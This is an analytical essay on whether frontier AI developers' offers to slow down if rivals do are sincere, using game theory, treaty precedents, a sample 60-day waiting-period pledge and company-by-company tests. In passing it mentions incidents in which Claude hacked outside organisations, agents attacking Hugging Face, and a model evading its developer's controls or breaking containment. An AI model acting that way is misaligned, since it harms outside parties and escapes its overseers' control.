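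METR's guess that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration is even less certain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that employees answering informal Slack polls estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers, and because a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. METR also saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, though it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the study.

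METR could have overestimated the acceleration, because the index favours tasks that are easy to check and Anthropic may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. METR could also have underestimated it if some growth rates have risen again recently, or if automating more of the research speeds up progress further.

Readers can't settle these questions for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Mowshowitz reports that METR had submitted about 100 pages. McCandlish defended the cuts, saying details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern for anyone who wants a slowdown, but the redactions mean OpenAI would have to take METR's word about Anthropic.

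There are some grounds for taking METR's word. In May, METR (2026) published its view that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, so it does publish findings its hosts dislike. Its team had not expected a large acceleration this time, which makes it less likely that their expectations shaped the result. Access also exposed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that the public version of Anthropic's August report put the acceleration below a factor of two, while the private version added that it was plausible that the company had exceeded two overall.

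A rival could not use the November finding to enforce a promise about speed. Suppose Anthropic pledged to cut its pace from twice the old rate to one and a half times. Both figures are well inside METR's range of 1.3 to 3, so even 11 weeks of unusually deep access would not have been enough to tell whether Anthropic had complied. To be checkable, a pledge has to cover actions, such as starting a training run or using a model before a certain date.

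### A contract that waits for enough signatures

A developer can avoid slowing down alone by signing a contract that binds nobody until all the necessary parties have signed. In the assurance game with one rival, a joint slowdown is worth 4 to the developer and a joint race is worth 2. If the rival doesn't sign, the developer gets 2 whether or not it signed. If the rival does sign, the developer gets 4 by signing and 2 by refusing. So it should sign no matter how little it trusts its rival to sign. Even a developer that would get 5 by racing while its rival slowed down should sign, because if it refused, both would race. This assumes that the contract holds once it takes effect.

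The number of signatures required changes the incentives. If four out of five are enough, a developer that expects the other four to sign can stay out and collect its payoff of 5. If the contract needs all five, no developer can do this, but any one of them can block it.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 shows how a requirement for unanimity can keep an agreement from taking effect. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, but it takes effect only after 44 named states have ratified it. These states were chosen because they took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors. At the end of 2025, 35 of the 44 ratifications were in place. The missing nine were those of the United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Egypt and Iran. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. India, which objected to the condition from the start,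 never signed.

The treaty has still been useful. Its organisation built a worldwide monitoring network without waiting for the last signatures, and the network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. But no one can demand an on-site inspection under the treaty until it takes effect. Developers could likewise give a common evaluator access before they agree on any slowdown. They should also keep the list of required signatories short. If Meta is most likely to refuse, four companies could begin without it, under a contract that lapses if evaluators or public tests show that Meta is within, say, a month of the leader.

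### Matching a rival step by step

Two developers can instead move in small steps. One waits 14 days before using a new model in research, the other does the same, the first extends its wait to 21 days, and so on. Neither risks much more than the latest step. But one of them has to move first, because two companies that each promise to match the other can both keep the promise by doing nothing.

Matching also depends on how quickly each developer can discover that the other has cheated. Suppose that each month a joint slowdown is worth 4 to a developer, secretly racing while the other slows down is worth 5, and a joint race is worth 2. Once someone discovers the cheating, both race for good. Suppose also that the race has a 25 per cent chance of ending each month, perhaps because one company has pulled too far ahead to catch. Cheating then benefits a developer only if it stays hidden for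 at least four months. If the monthly chance were 10 per cent, it would have to stay hidden for 11 months, and if it were 50 per cent, for two. METR took about 12 weeks from starting its study to publishing it, which would be quick enough at 10 or 25 per cent but too slow at 50. Matching therefore requires faster checks as AI speeds up and the race could end sooner.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests in this way from 1958 to 1961, without a treaty or inspectors. The Soviet Union announced a halt in March 1958 and reserved the right to resume if the others kept testing, which they did. In August President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year from 31 October, when talks were due to begin, if the Soviet Union stopped too. All three hurried to finish tests before that date. The Soviet Union then tested twice in the first days of November. Eisenhower declared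 that this freed the United States from its promise, and a strict rule of matching would have ended the moratorium in its first week, but he kept the promise anyway and the moratorium lasted almost three years.

The moratorium on nuclear testing ended when the Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume, and began testing on 1 September. The series included the largest nuclear explosion ever and must have taken months to prepare, so the Soviet Union had kept its promise not to test while preparing to break it. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks, but needed until the following April to start a new series in the atmosphere. An AI developer could likewise stockpile chips, data and untried algorithms while its training runs were on hold. A matching pledge should therefore require advance notice of resumption and let evaluators see preparations.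 It should also tolerate small or ambiguous breaches. The American, British and Soviet governments had a great advantage over AI developers, because they could detect a large explosion from outside the country that set it off.

The European Union made a conditional offer in a single large step. In March 2007 its leaders promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 20 per cent below their 1990 level by 2020, whatever others did. They would raise the cut to 30 per cent if other developed countries committed to "comparable" reductions and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately, but they set no figure for either condition. The Union never adopted the higher target, even after the European Commission estimated in 2010 that the recession had lowered the yearly cost of meeting it to €81 billion, only €11 billion more than the original estimate for 20 per cent.

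By 2020 emissions were 31 per cent below the 1990 level anyway, according to the European Environment Agency, though the pandemic accounted for part of the fall. The offer did not get the Union the agreement it wanted, and its influence on other countries is hard to know. Anthropic's waiting period has the same structure, since the company waits 14 days alone and wants everybody to wait 60 to 90. Anthropic could avoid the Union's vagueness by publishing a schedule, for example promising to wait 30 days once OpenAI waits 14, and 60 once Google DeepMind also waits 14.

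### A law for everyone

A statute would bind every American developer on the same day, including those that would never sign a contract, and would avoid the antitrust problem of competitors agreeing on a pace. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed in June that frontier developers be required to publish regular risk reports and engage independent evaluators. According to The Decoder, the proposal also includes civil penalties for false statements, protection for whistleblowers, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies can't choose the most lenient one. That system would answer the objection that Anthropic currently chooses who inspects it.

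A law's force depends on its wording, which the companies help to write. Tech Trenches describes a 37-page draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress in October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could go to court to stop a model, and only if the model posed an immediate threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Regulators could hardly have used that power to impose a routine waiting period. Amodei's November proposals are much stronger, but nobody has published a bill that contains the speed limit.

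Companies can also meet a requirement on paper without changing what they do. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could write risk-report requirements that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game, and he points out that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept another as its real policy. A fixed waiting period is harder to meet with paperwork alone, provided somebody reads the logs.

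### A price for breaking the promise

The 2-point fine turns a prisoner's dilemma back into an assurance game only if evaluators catch every breach. If they catch half, the fine must be 4 points to have the same average effect, and if they catch one in ten, it must be 20.

It would be hard to set a fine large enough to deter a developer from breaking its promise. A billion dollars is about 1.2 per cent of Anthropic's $81 billion share offering, and a company that expected to win the race to superintelligence might gladly pay it. Developers could instead give shares or reserved computing power to a trustee before the slowdown starts, so that nobody has to collect from the winner afterwards. Forfeited assets should not go to rivals, who would then have a reason to make accusations.

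### A sample pledge

The following pledge fills in all four blanks (who must join, what slows, by how much and what counts as proof) and borrows from each of the four designs except a law:

> This pledge takes effect when Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all signed it. Each signatory will wait 60 days before using a new frontier model, or anything the model produces, in work meant to make AI models more capable. The wait starts when any saved version of the model outscores every model the signatory already uses in research, on tests chosen by evaluators whom the signatory did not choose. Safety work is exempt if the evaluators approve the project first. The evaluators read the log of every job run on the model and interview staff in private. Every 14 days they publish one word: kept, broken or unclear. Two "unclear" reports in a row count as a breach. A signatory in breach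 forfeits its deposit, and the others may stop waiting after 14 days' notice.

The third clause covers saved versions because a developer could otherwise keep training a model indefinitely and never declare it finished. A determined signatory could still escape in several ways:

| What the signatory does | Could better drafting stop it? |
|---|---|
| Trains several lines of models at once, so that one leaves its waiting period every week | Yes, by allowing one new frontier model per period, at a much higher cost to the signatory |
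| Builds a model that is excellent at research but mediocre on the tests | Partly, if evaluators keep changing the tests |
| Presents work on more efficient training as safety work | Partly; many projects really do serve both purposes |
| Has a partner or a new company outside the pledge do the research | Partly, by covering affiliates, though not an independent firm |
| Gives the older model far more computing power | Only by capping research computing too |
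| Withholds records until the evaluators write "unclear", then leaves | No; a larger deposit only makes it dearer |

The first of these would weaken a waiting period the most. If a company had enough lines of models in training, its researchers would always have a fresh model to work with. The pledge would delay their research once, by 60 days, and progress could then continue at nearly its old rate. A wait slows progress repeatedly only if work on each model can't begin until the previous one has finished its waiting period.

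## Is the conditional support sincere or strategic?

No developer has signed a pledge like that one, so outsiders can only judge the offers that companies have made by what they say and do. A developer that says it would slow down if its rivals did might be making any of these:

- **A sincere promise.** It would slow down if the others did.
- **A sincere wish.** Its leaders would like everyone to slow down but have not made up their minds to act, and might find a reason to carry on if the others slowed.
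- **A bluff.** It gains something by making the offer and expects that the condition will fail, so that it never has to deliver.
- **A mixture.** It would keep a small promise but not a large one, or its chief executive means it and the board doesn't.

Anthropic's profiting from Amodei's warnings doesn't prove that he is bluffing, though his critics often treat it as proof. A company that sells smoke alarms gains by telling people that fires are dangerous, and the warning is still true. Amodei openly expects responsible conduct to benefit the company. He writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If so, being careful helps Anthropic hire, whether or not the company is sincere.

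Alberto points out that Amodei was calling for safety regulation long before he had any power to impose it, and Amodei says his work on AI risk dates to 2016, before Anthropic existed. This is good evidence that he believes in the danger, but weaker evidence about what Anthropic would do if OpenAI stopped.

### Why a promise alone tells a rival so little

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it doesn't affect the speaker's payoff or bind the speaker. In *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990), Robert Aumann argued that cheap talk can be worthless even between players who both want to cooperate. His argument applies to the assurance game, in which each developer gets 4 from a joint slowdown, 0 from slowing alone, 3 from racing alone and 2 from a joint race.

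Suppose Anthropic tells OpenAI that it will slow down. If Anthropic means it, its payoff is 4 if OpenAI slows too and 0 if OpenAI races. If Anthropic secretly plans to race, perhaps because it doesn't trust OpenAI, its payoff is 3 if OpenAI slows and 2 if OpenAI races. Either way, Anthropic does better if OpenAI slows, so it would make the same promise whether or not it meant it, and OpenAI learns nothing from hearing it.

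A developer has a reason to promise a slowdown it doesn't intend only if racing alone is worth more to it than racing together. If it relied on copying its rivals' advances, racing alone might be worth less. It would then want its rivals to race whenever it planned to race itself, and would have no reason to make a false promise. Few frontier developers are in that position.

Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, took Aumann's argument seriously but suspected that talk would help anyway. If OpenAI believes Anthropic's promise and slows, Anthropic gets 4 by keeping its word and 3 by breaking it, so it does better to keep the promise. A speaker who has not yet decided what to do can make the promise, expect it to work, and then keep it, so Aumann's argument is strongest when the speaker has already decided.

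Gary Charness (2000) tested this in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*. Students played games with Aumann's structure for money, and one player in each pair could send the other a nonbinding message about which move she intended to make. In some sessions she sent the message before choosing her move, and in others she chose first. Pairs reached the best joint outcome much more often when the message came before the sender's choice than when nobody could send one, which counts against Aumann. Messages helped less when the sender had already chosen.

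*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (2001), by Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton, found more support for Aumann's argument. It compared coordination games and found that agreements were more fragile when each player gained from the other's cooperation regardless of her own choice. So talk can help, but less in the kind of game developers are probably playing.

Developers also partly resemble the senders who had already chosen. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. It could use much of that to serve customers during a slowdown, but it made those commitments expecting to grow. A chief executive also has a larger audience than a student does. When Amodei addresses OpenAI,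 he is also addressing investors, recruits, legislators and voters, and he may benefit if they believe him, even if OpenAI ignores him.

### What a bluffing company would not copy

An expensive campaign about responsibility doesn't, on its own, show whether a developer's conditional support is sincere. Suppose a joint race is worth 2 to both a sincere developer and a bluffing one. If the sincere developer persuades its rival to slow down, it slows down too, and the joint slowdown is worth 4 to it, a gain of 2. If the bluffing developer persuades its rival to slow down, it races alone, which is worth 5 to it, a gain of 3. The bluffing developer would therefore pay more to look trustworthy.

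A costly signal has to hurt a pretender more than a sincere developer, and a deposit can do this. Suppose both developers hand over something worth 4 and get it back if they slow once their rival does. A sincere developer slows and gets its deposit back. A developer that makes the deposit and then races gets a payoff of 5 minus 4, or 1, which is less than the 2 it would have had with no promise.

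Delaying a model sets every developer back, but a developer that worries about the danger gets a safer model in return, while one that doesn't worry gets little. Even a modest delay can therefore be stronger evidence of sincerity than many essays, though it isn't proof. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer thinks a developer's promise is equally likely to be sincere or a bluff. If 90 per cent of sincere developers and 80 per cent of bluffing ones would call for a joint slowdown, hearing such a call raises the chance of sincerity only from 50 to 53 per cent. If 60 per cent of sincere developers and 20 per cent of bluffing ones would delay a model without an accident to prompt them, seeing that delay raises the chance from 50 to 75 per cent.

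This reasoning suggests five questions to ask about any developer:

- **Cost:** has it given up something that a company indifferent to safety would have kept?
- **Specificity:** could an outsider tell when its condition had been met?
- **Willingness to be bound:** does it support giving someone else the power to stop it?
- **Consistency:** does it tell investors and legislators what it tells the public?
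- **Response:** when rivals do part of what it asked, does it do part of what it offered?

### Musk and the pause letter of 2023

Elon Musk signed the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month halt to training models stronger than GPT-4. He had registered xAI in Nevada about two weeks before the letter appeared. In April he said on television that he would build a rival to ChatGPT. In July he announced the company and said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic, so xAI would build it too.

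Elon Musk gave up nothing by signing the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models, because xAI had no model to pause. The pause would have given a new company time to hire staff and buy chips while OpenAI's training was on hold. When the letter came out, the public didn't know that Musk was starting a competitor.

Musk didn't break the letter's terms, though. xAI released its first model, Grok, in November 2023, after the six months would have ended, and by xAI's own figures it was weaker than GPT-4. He had also been warning about AI for years and may well have wanted the pause. The episode shows that someone can sincerely ask for a pause, expect not to get it, and prepare to race in the meantime, so his signature didn't mean that he would hold back himself.

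Amodei did not sign the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training models stronger than GPT-4. Anthropic was behind OpenAI at the time, and the pause would have helped it catch up. If Anthropic simply favoured whatever slowdown suited it, it would have had good reason to support this one.

### Anthropic's share listing

Suspicion of Anthropic in 2026 is mostly about money. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially filed for a share offering. Amodei published his first pacing essay in September, and the company released its public prospectus in October and listed on 19 November. The listing raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Amodei published his second essay eleven days after the listing. Tech Trenches argues that each of the company's warnings in 2026 came close to a product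 launch or a financing event.

The second essay came out within eleven days of an Anthropic launch or financing event, but the company has so many of these that they would be hard to avoid. Between the two essays it released models on 22 September and 9 November, published its prospectus on 26 October and listed on 19 November. Of the 80 days from the first essay to the second, 69 fall within eleven days of one of those events, so an essay published on a random day in that period would have had an 86 per cent chance of being that close to one.

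The September essay is easier to explain as marketing than the November one. Carolina Milanesi, an analyst quoted by TheWrap, said that public investors "are being asked to pay for" safety credibility and that the essay reinforced it. Anthropic had sold the shares by 30 November, so a second essay could not raise the price it got for them. The Tech Portal reports that the founders can't sell their own shares for up to a year. A higher share price still helps with hiring and later fundraising, but a company that wanted the delay to help its offering would have publicized it more beforehand.

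Anthropic first disclosed the delay to investors, in the risk section of its prospectus. The same section warned that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic thus presented the same thing to investors and the public, first as a danger to profits and then as evidence of responsibility. I would not make much of the general warning, since listing a risk protects a company from lawsuits. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risk factors in the filing, against 38 in SpaceX's. I would give more weight to the disclosure of the delay, since it is a statement of fact that Anthropic made while investors were still deciding what to pay.

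The prospectus is less reassuring about self-improvement. Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as making recursive self-improvement the core business plan and claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. He also concludes that, apart from embedded evaluators, Anthropic will pace itself only if the industry does. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned investors that new models might arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

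On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told the public what outcome it would like and told investors what it would do if that outcome didn't happen. A developer in an assurance game could say both honestly. But the two messages differ considerably in emphasis, and someone who read only the essays would not guess that the company regards automating its own research as necessary for survival.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control, and would not give in to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise did not depend on what rivals did. That is hard to reconcile with a plan to slow down only if others do, unless he is already confident that Anthropic's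 current speed is safe.

The founders have the power to keep that promise. They hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote, so Anthropic can't credibly say later that its new shareholders forced it to race. Outside shareholders can't force it to slow down either. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, but Mowshowitz finds that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust.

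### Would Anthropic profit from a real slowdown?

Yeni Şafak reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter covered by the company's filing. A company that stopped alone for six months would have nothing new to sell, while its rivals would. If everyone stopped, its models would stay among the best for longer. That gives Anthropic an ordinary reason to prefer a joint slowdown to slowing down alone, and its preference would be sincere.

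However, a slowdown would expose Anthropic to cheaper competitors. Freely downloadable models trail closed ones by only about four months, according to the research institute Epoch AI, and the Chinese developer Moonshot sells Kimi K3.1 Pro for half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. If the law slowed only frontier companies, those competitors could catch up. Anthropic would still owe at least $417 billion for chips and servers, nearly 13 years of revenue at the rate it earned in the first half of 2026.

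I think this weakens the claim that Amodei wants a slowdown to make money from it. Anthropic could still profit from *asking* for one. A company that was bluffing would want its request to be popular but the law never to pass, so what Anthropic asks of Congress in private would be especially informative.

### The draft bill

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing members of Congress its draft bill, which sets a threshold of $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays the report, the risk would also have to be foreseeable and imminent and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

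According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the bill would give registered evaluators, whom the developers could pay, 72 hours to report an imminent risk. It would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

That last provision seems the hardest to reconcile with Anthropic's public position. The Miami Herald reported that the company had asked Congress in June not to block state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. A bill with such a high bar for action probably doesn't qualify. The draft also contained no limit on the pace of development, though Amodei had called for one a month earlier.

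Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a long statement. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes it at length. Cimino made these points:

- The draft translated a framework that Anthropic had published in June, and did not include everything the company wanted.
- The ideas in the pacing essay were so new that staff were still working out whether and how to turn them into law.
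- The thresholds came directly from California law, though it was probably time to reconsider them.
- A court could halt a developer's *internal* use of a model, and developers would have to report a model that broke containment and reached outside systems.
- Anthropic would revise the language on state law to give states a larger role.

Mowshowitz grants that the power over internal use is a big improvement. It would let a court stop the activity that matters most for recursive self-improvement, and would bind Anthropic as much as anyone. But he thinks that the draft as a whole is weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House, and that the attack on Hugging Face would not have triggered the power to block a model. The draft tests for foreseeable risk, so a court might have considered what the same agents could do next, but the word "imminent" makes that case hard to win.

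Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI also called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but he found it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done. A fair test has to include that comparison. Nobody has leaked a draft bill from Google or xAI, and Anthropic may look inconsistent partly because it wrote its requests down.

Cimino's explanation is believable for the waiting period, which Amodei did not make public until 30 November. It is less convincing for the state rules, on which Anthropic had held a position since 2024. By his second essay, Amodei wanted any federal bill to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic may have listened to its critics, or it may have asked for more once the midterm elections had made a stronger bill realistic. Either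 way, Anthropic asked for less in private, when few people were looking, than it did in public.

Anthropic's record on binding rules is better over a longer period. In 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a California law on frontier safety that applies to its own models. The endorsement was a fairly small sacrifice, since the company already published much of what the law requires. Opposing the White House was a larger one. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the company was lobbying against a federal bill to stop states from regulating AI, and that this had angered officials. The bill would have freed Anthropic, like other developers, from state rules, so a company that cared only about its costs would not have opposed it.

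It is hard to tell from lobbying totals alone whether a company sincerely supports a law, because it would have to lobby either to pass the law or to weaken it. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

### Do the rules favour Anthropic?

Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine, but says that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them when they get in its way. Tech Trenches argues that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford government tests, embedded evaluators and a waiting period, but that these are a heavy burden on a smaller company trying to reach the frontier.

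The objection is sound for audits and evaluators, which cost roughly the same however much a company earns. But the waiting period mainly burdens whoever is ahead, because only a significantly more capable model triggers it. A challenger still catching up might never have to wait. If Anthropic only wanted to protect its position, it could have asked for the audits and left out the wait, which is roughly what it did in the October draft. Adding the wait in November made the package less favourable to the leader.

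### Applying the same tests to everyone

OpenAI can cite its postponed stock market listing as evidence that its support is sincere. Altman told *Fortune* in September that "given everything happening with safety" it would be a bad time to go public, according to TheWrap. But Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI plans to wait until 2027 to see how the market receives other companies' listings. Both reasons may be true. Anthropic decided to go ahead with its listing, which Karpf cites as proof that Amodei's worry comes second to his ambitions. Postponing a share sale doesn't slow down any model, however, and a company can go public and still train more slowly.

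OpenAI's costly pause in September is evidence that its conditional support is sincere, although an incident prompted the pause. Its argument for shared standards is weaker evidence, because a developer that hoped to hold its rivals back would make the same argument.

The companies that endorsed Amodei's essay also have financial ties to Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic agreed to pay Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, up to $120.5 billion for computing power, in deals made between May and October. Google holds a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offering price, according to The Tech Portal. Neither company would simply benefit if Anthropic failed, so their praise for its chief executive is weaker evidence than praise from a pure rival. The same ties could make a real agreement easier, since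 Google loses less if Anthropic gets ahead.

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Held Mythos back; delayed its next model without an incident | Paused training and shelved a model, mostly after incidents | None known | None known | Delayed a Muse model, perhaps after an incident |
| Specificity | 60–90 days and five principles | Thresholds without numbers | Tests 30 days before launch; a pause of no stated length | Review by rivals for a week or two | Makes no conditional offer |
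| Willingness to be bound | Backs SB 53 and a strong law; dropped its promise to pause | Promised evaluators but had no plan by mid-October | Proposed a standards body; gave METR access | Stayed out of METR's report | Gave METR access; opposes collective limits |
| Consistency | Weaker in the draft bill than in public | Cites safety for a delay that also suits it commercially | Hassabis favours slowing; Google advertises self-improvement | Poor in 2023 | Good |
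| Response | Delayed pretraining after OpenAI's pause, but gave other reasons | Matched the promise of evaluators in words | Kept releasing models | None known | Offers none |

Anthropic has the best record on cost and specificity, and the evidence is consistent with its support being partly sincere and partly strategic. It has carried out waits of two weeks and delays of six weeks, so its offer to join others in slowdowns of that length is probably sincere. Nothing it has done shows that it would keep to a year-long slowdown. OpenAI paused in September, and by 26 October Anthropic had decided to delay its own pretraining. The delay would look like reciprocity if Amodei had described it that way, but he said it was for security and alignment.

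OpenAI's support for a conditional slowdown seems stronger than a wish but weaker than a promise. The company has lost time and at least one product launch, but it has not said what a rival would have to do for it to slow further.

Google DeepMind's conditional support is most naturally read as a wish. Hassabis said in January that he would advocate a pause if everyone joined, and nothing suggests that he was lying. But he doesn't decide alone what Google releases, and Google released four Gemini 4 models this autumn while OpenAI and Anthropic were holding work back. Google might answer that it was catching up. It had already fully or mostly trained those models when the others paused, so what it trains next will be more informative than what it has just released.

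xAI has the least to show. Musk's endorsement in September was as cheap as his signature in 2023, and this time he has a large company that could have delayed something.

Meta hasn't offered to slow down if others do, so there is no such offer whose sincerity can be judged. Zuckerberg says each developer should set its own pace. Mowshowitz cites a report that Meta put $65 million into the midterm elections, in what he calls an anti-regulation effort, and then took $25 million of it back. A rival deciding whether to slow down learns more from this than from Musk's three words of agreement, because it at least knows that Meta won't slow down without a law.

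## Should a developer that takes the danger seriously stop alone?

A developer that doubts its rivals will ever slow down can still stop by itself. According to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible, but agreeing to do so may be*, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, pointed out in September that the companies don't need anyone's approval to stop. People argued at length that autumn about whether a company that thinks AI might kill everyone *ought* to stop, after Scott Alexander published the post *Against SURA*.

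Alexander coined the label SURA, "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", for three demands, which Mowshowitz quotes. Companies that take the danger seriously must stop, even if they expect the race to go on without them. Their employees should resign, including those who work on safety and those who think their company is better than its competitors. A country that takes the danger seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if it expects other countries to continue. Alexander complains that SURA comes "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

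He does want a global pause, which he calls Plan A. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes how the United States and China could make such a deal without trusting each other. Chip factories, the companies that buy chips and the data centres that house them would register with governments and submit to inspections. Eventually the chips would carry software that let either country halt them. But Alexander thinks Plan A probably won't happen. He worries that SURA would ruin his fallback, Plan C, in which careful companies build a lead and use it to work on safety, because a company that has stopped can't build a lead.

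Mowshowitz answered the post point by point. Häggström and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, took the same side. Mowshowitz thinks the practical differences are smaller than they look, because almost nobody holds the full version of SURA.

### Four reasons to keep going

The case for staying in the race rests on four premises, some of which Alexander shares with Amodei. They are that rivals would continue if one developer stopped, that those rivals are less careful, that a leading company improves the whole industry's norms and safety research, and that a global agreement will probably fail, so somebody has to prepare for a race.

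It is hard to dispute that rivals would carry on if one developer stopped. Ten days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched it on one index of capabilities and trailed it by three points on another. If Anthropic had stopped that month, the frontier would have stayed about where it was.

But if Anthropic stopped, its rivals might carry on more slowly. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and without Anthropic, OpenAI would have one fewer competitor to keep up with and fewer advances to copy. However, some of Anthropic's staff, customers and chips would go to its rivals and speed them up, so rivals could end up either slower or faster overall. A commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, an October 2025 forum post, called Amodei one of the people most responsible for the race that Anthropic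 uses to justify its actions. If this is even partly right, Anthropic can't assume the race would be the same without it.

The evidence that rivals are less careful is mixed. When Amodei defended Anthropic's record to Nathan Calvin in October, he cited the delay to Mythos, very strict filtering of biology questions, a clash with the Department of War and support for export controls. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the company gave up a lot by making these decisions, but thinks other considerations forced several of them. Calvin's complaints include Anthropic's letter to Congress about the incidents in which Claude hacked outside organisations. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back.

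Being more careful than xAI is also a low bar. The replacement argument requires only that Anthropic be better than whoever would replace it if it stopped, but Plan C depends on Anthropic being good enough to make a superintelligent system safe within a few months. Mowshowitz writes that a company can be the best available and still not be good enough.

Buterin objects that every side in a conflict thinks it is the good one. Alexander once wrote that rational debate favours whoever is right, while violence works equally well for anyone, so people who rely on violence can win only by coincidence. Buterin uses this distinction against him, arguing that Plan C is like violence because a large lead would help a reckless company just as much as a careful one. The reckless company may also sincerely believe that it is the careful one. The five American frontier developers can't all be more careful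 than the average of the other four, but all five could believe they are and stay in the race for that reason.

Amodei argues that a company at the frontier can influence industry norms by starting a "Race to the Top", in which it publishes safety techniques that others adopt and rivals copy the practices that win it recruits. OpenAI provides some evidence for this. By 19 November it had followed Anthropic in bringing in outside evaluators, though Mowshowitz calls them only "somewhat embedded".

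A company may not have to be in the lead to raise other developers' standards. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic commented after the White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place". But Amodei says in a footnote to his November essay that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. If he is right, leading gives Anthropic only some extra influence, which the company has to weigh against how much it speeds up the race. A leader can also lower standards, as GovAI feared would happen when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

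Mowshowitz agrees that a fallback is needed and considers this Alexander's strongest point. If a global pause is unlikely, much of humanity's chance of survival lies in futures without one, so somebody should prepare for them. He doubts that everybody should, because the world can pursue both a pause and a fallback while some people and groups work on only one. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* makes a related point about money. Far more of it seemed to go into surviving a race than into stopping one, so an extra dollar might do more good if spent on stopping the race, even if the donor expected that to fail. But frontier developers are harder to replace than donors. If Anthropic stops, the fallback, Plan C, depends on there being other careful companies to carry it out.

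The quality of the fallback matters just as much. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Alexander said that a really good version of Plan C would have a better than 90 per cent chance of working. He started from his overall estimate of a 25 per cent chance of doom and cut it to a little less than half, because such a world would be much better than the one he expects. Oliver Habryka, arguing with him, found it "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of six to 12 months. Mowshowitz doubts that the labs would carry out even a workable plan competently, or that they know what they would do with a superintelligence that obeyed them. Plan C also relies on AI to take over much of the safety research, and Mowshowitz notes in *AI #194* that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on such tasks.

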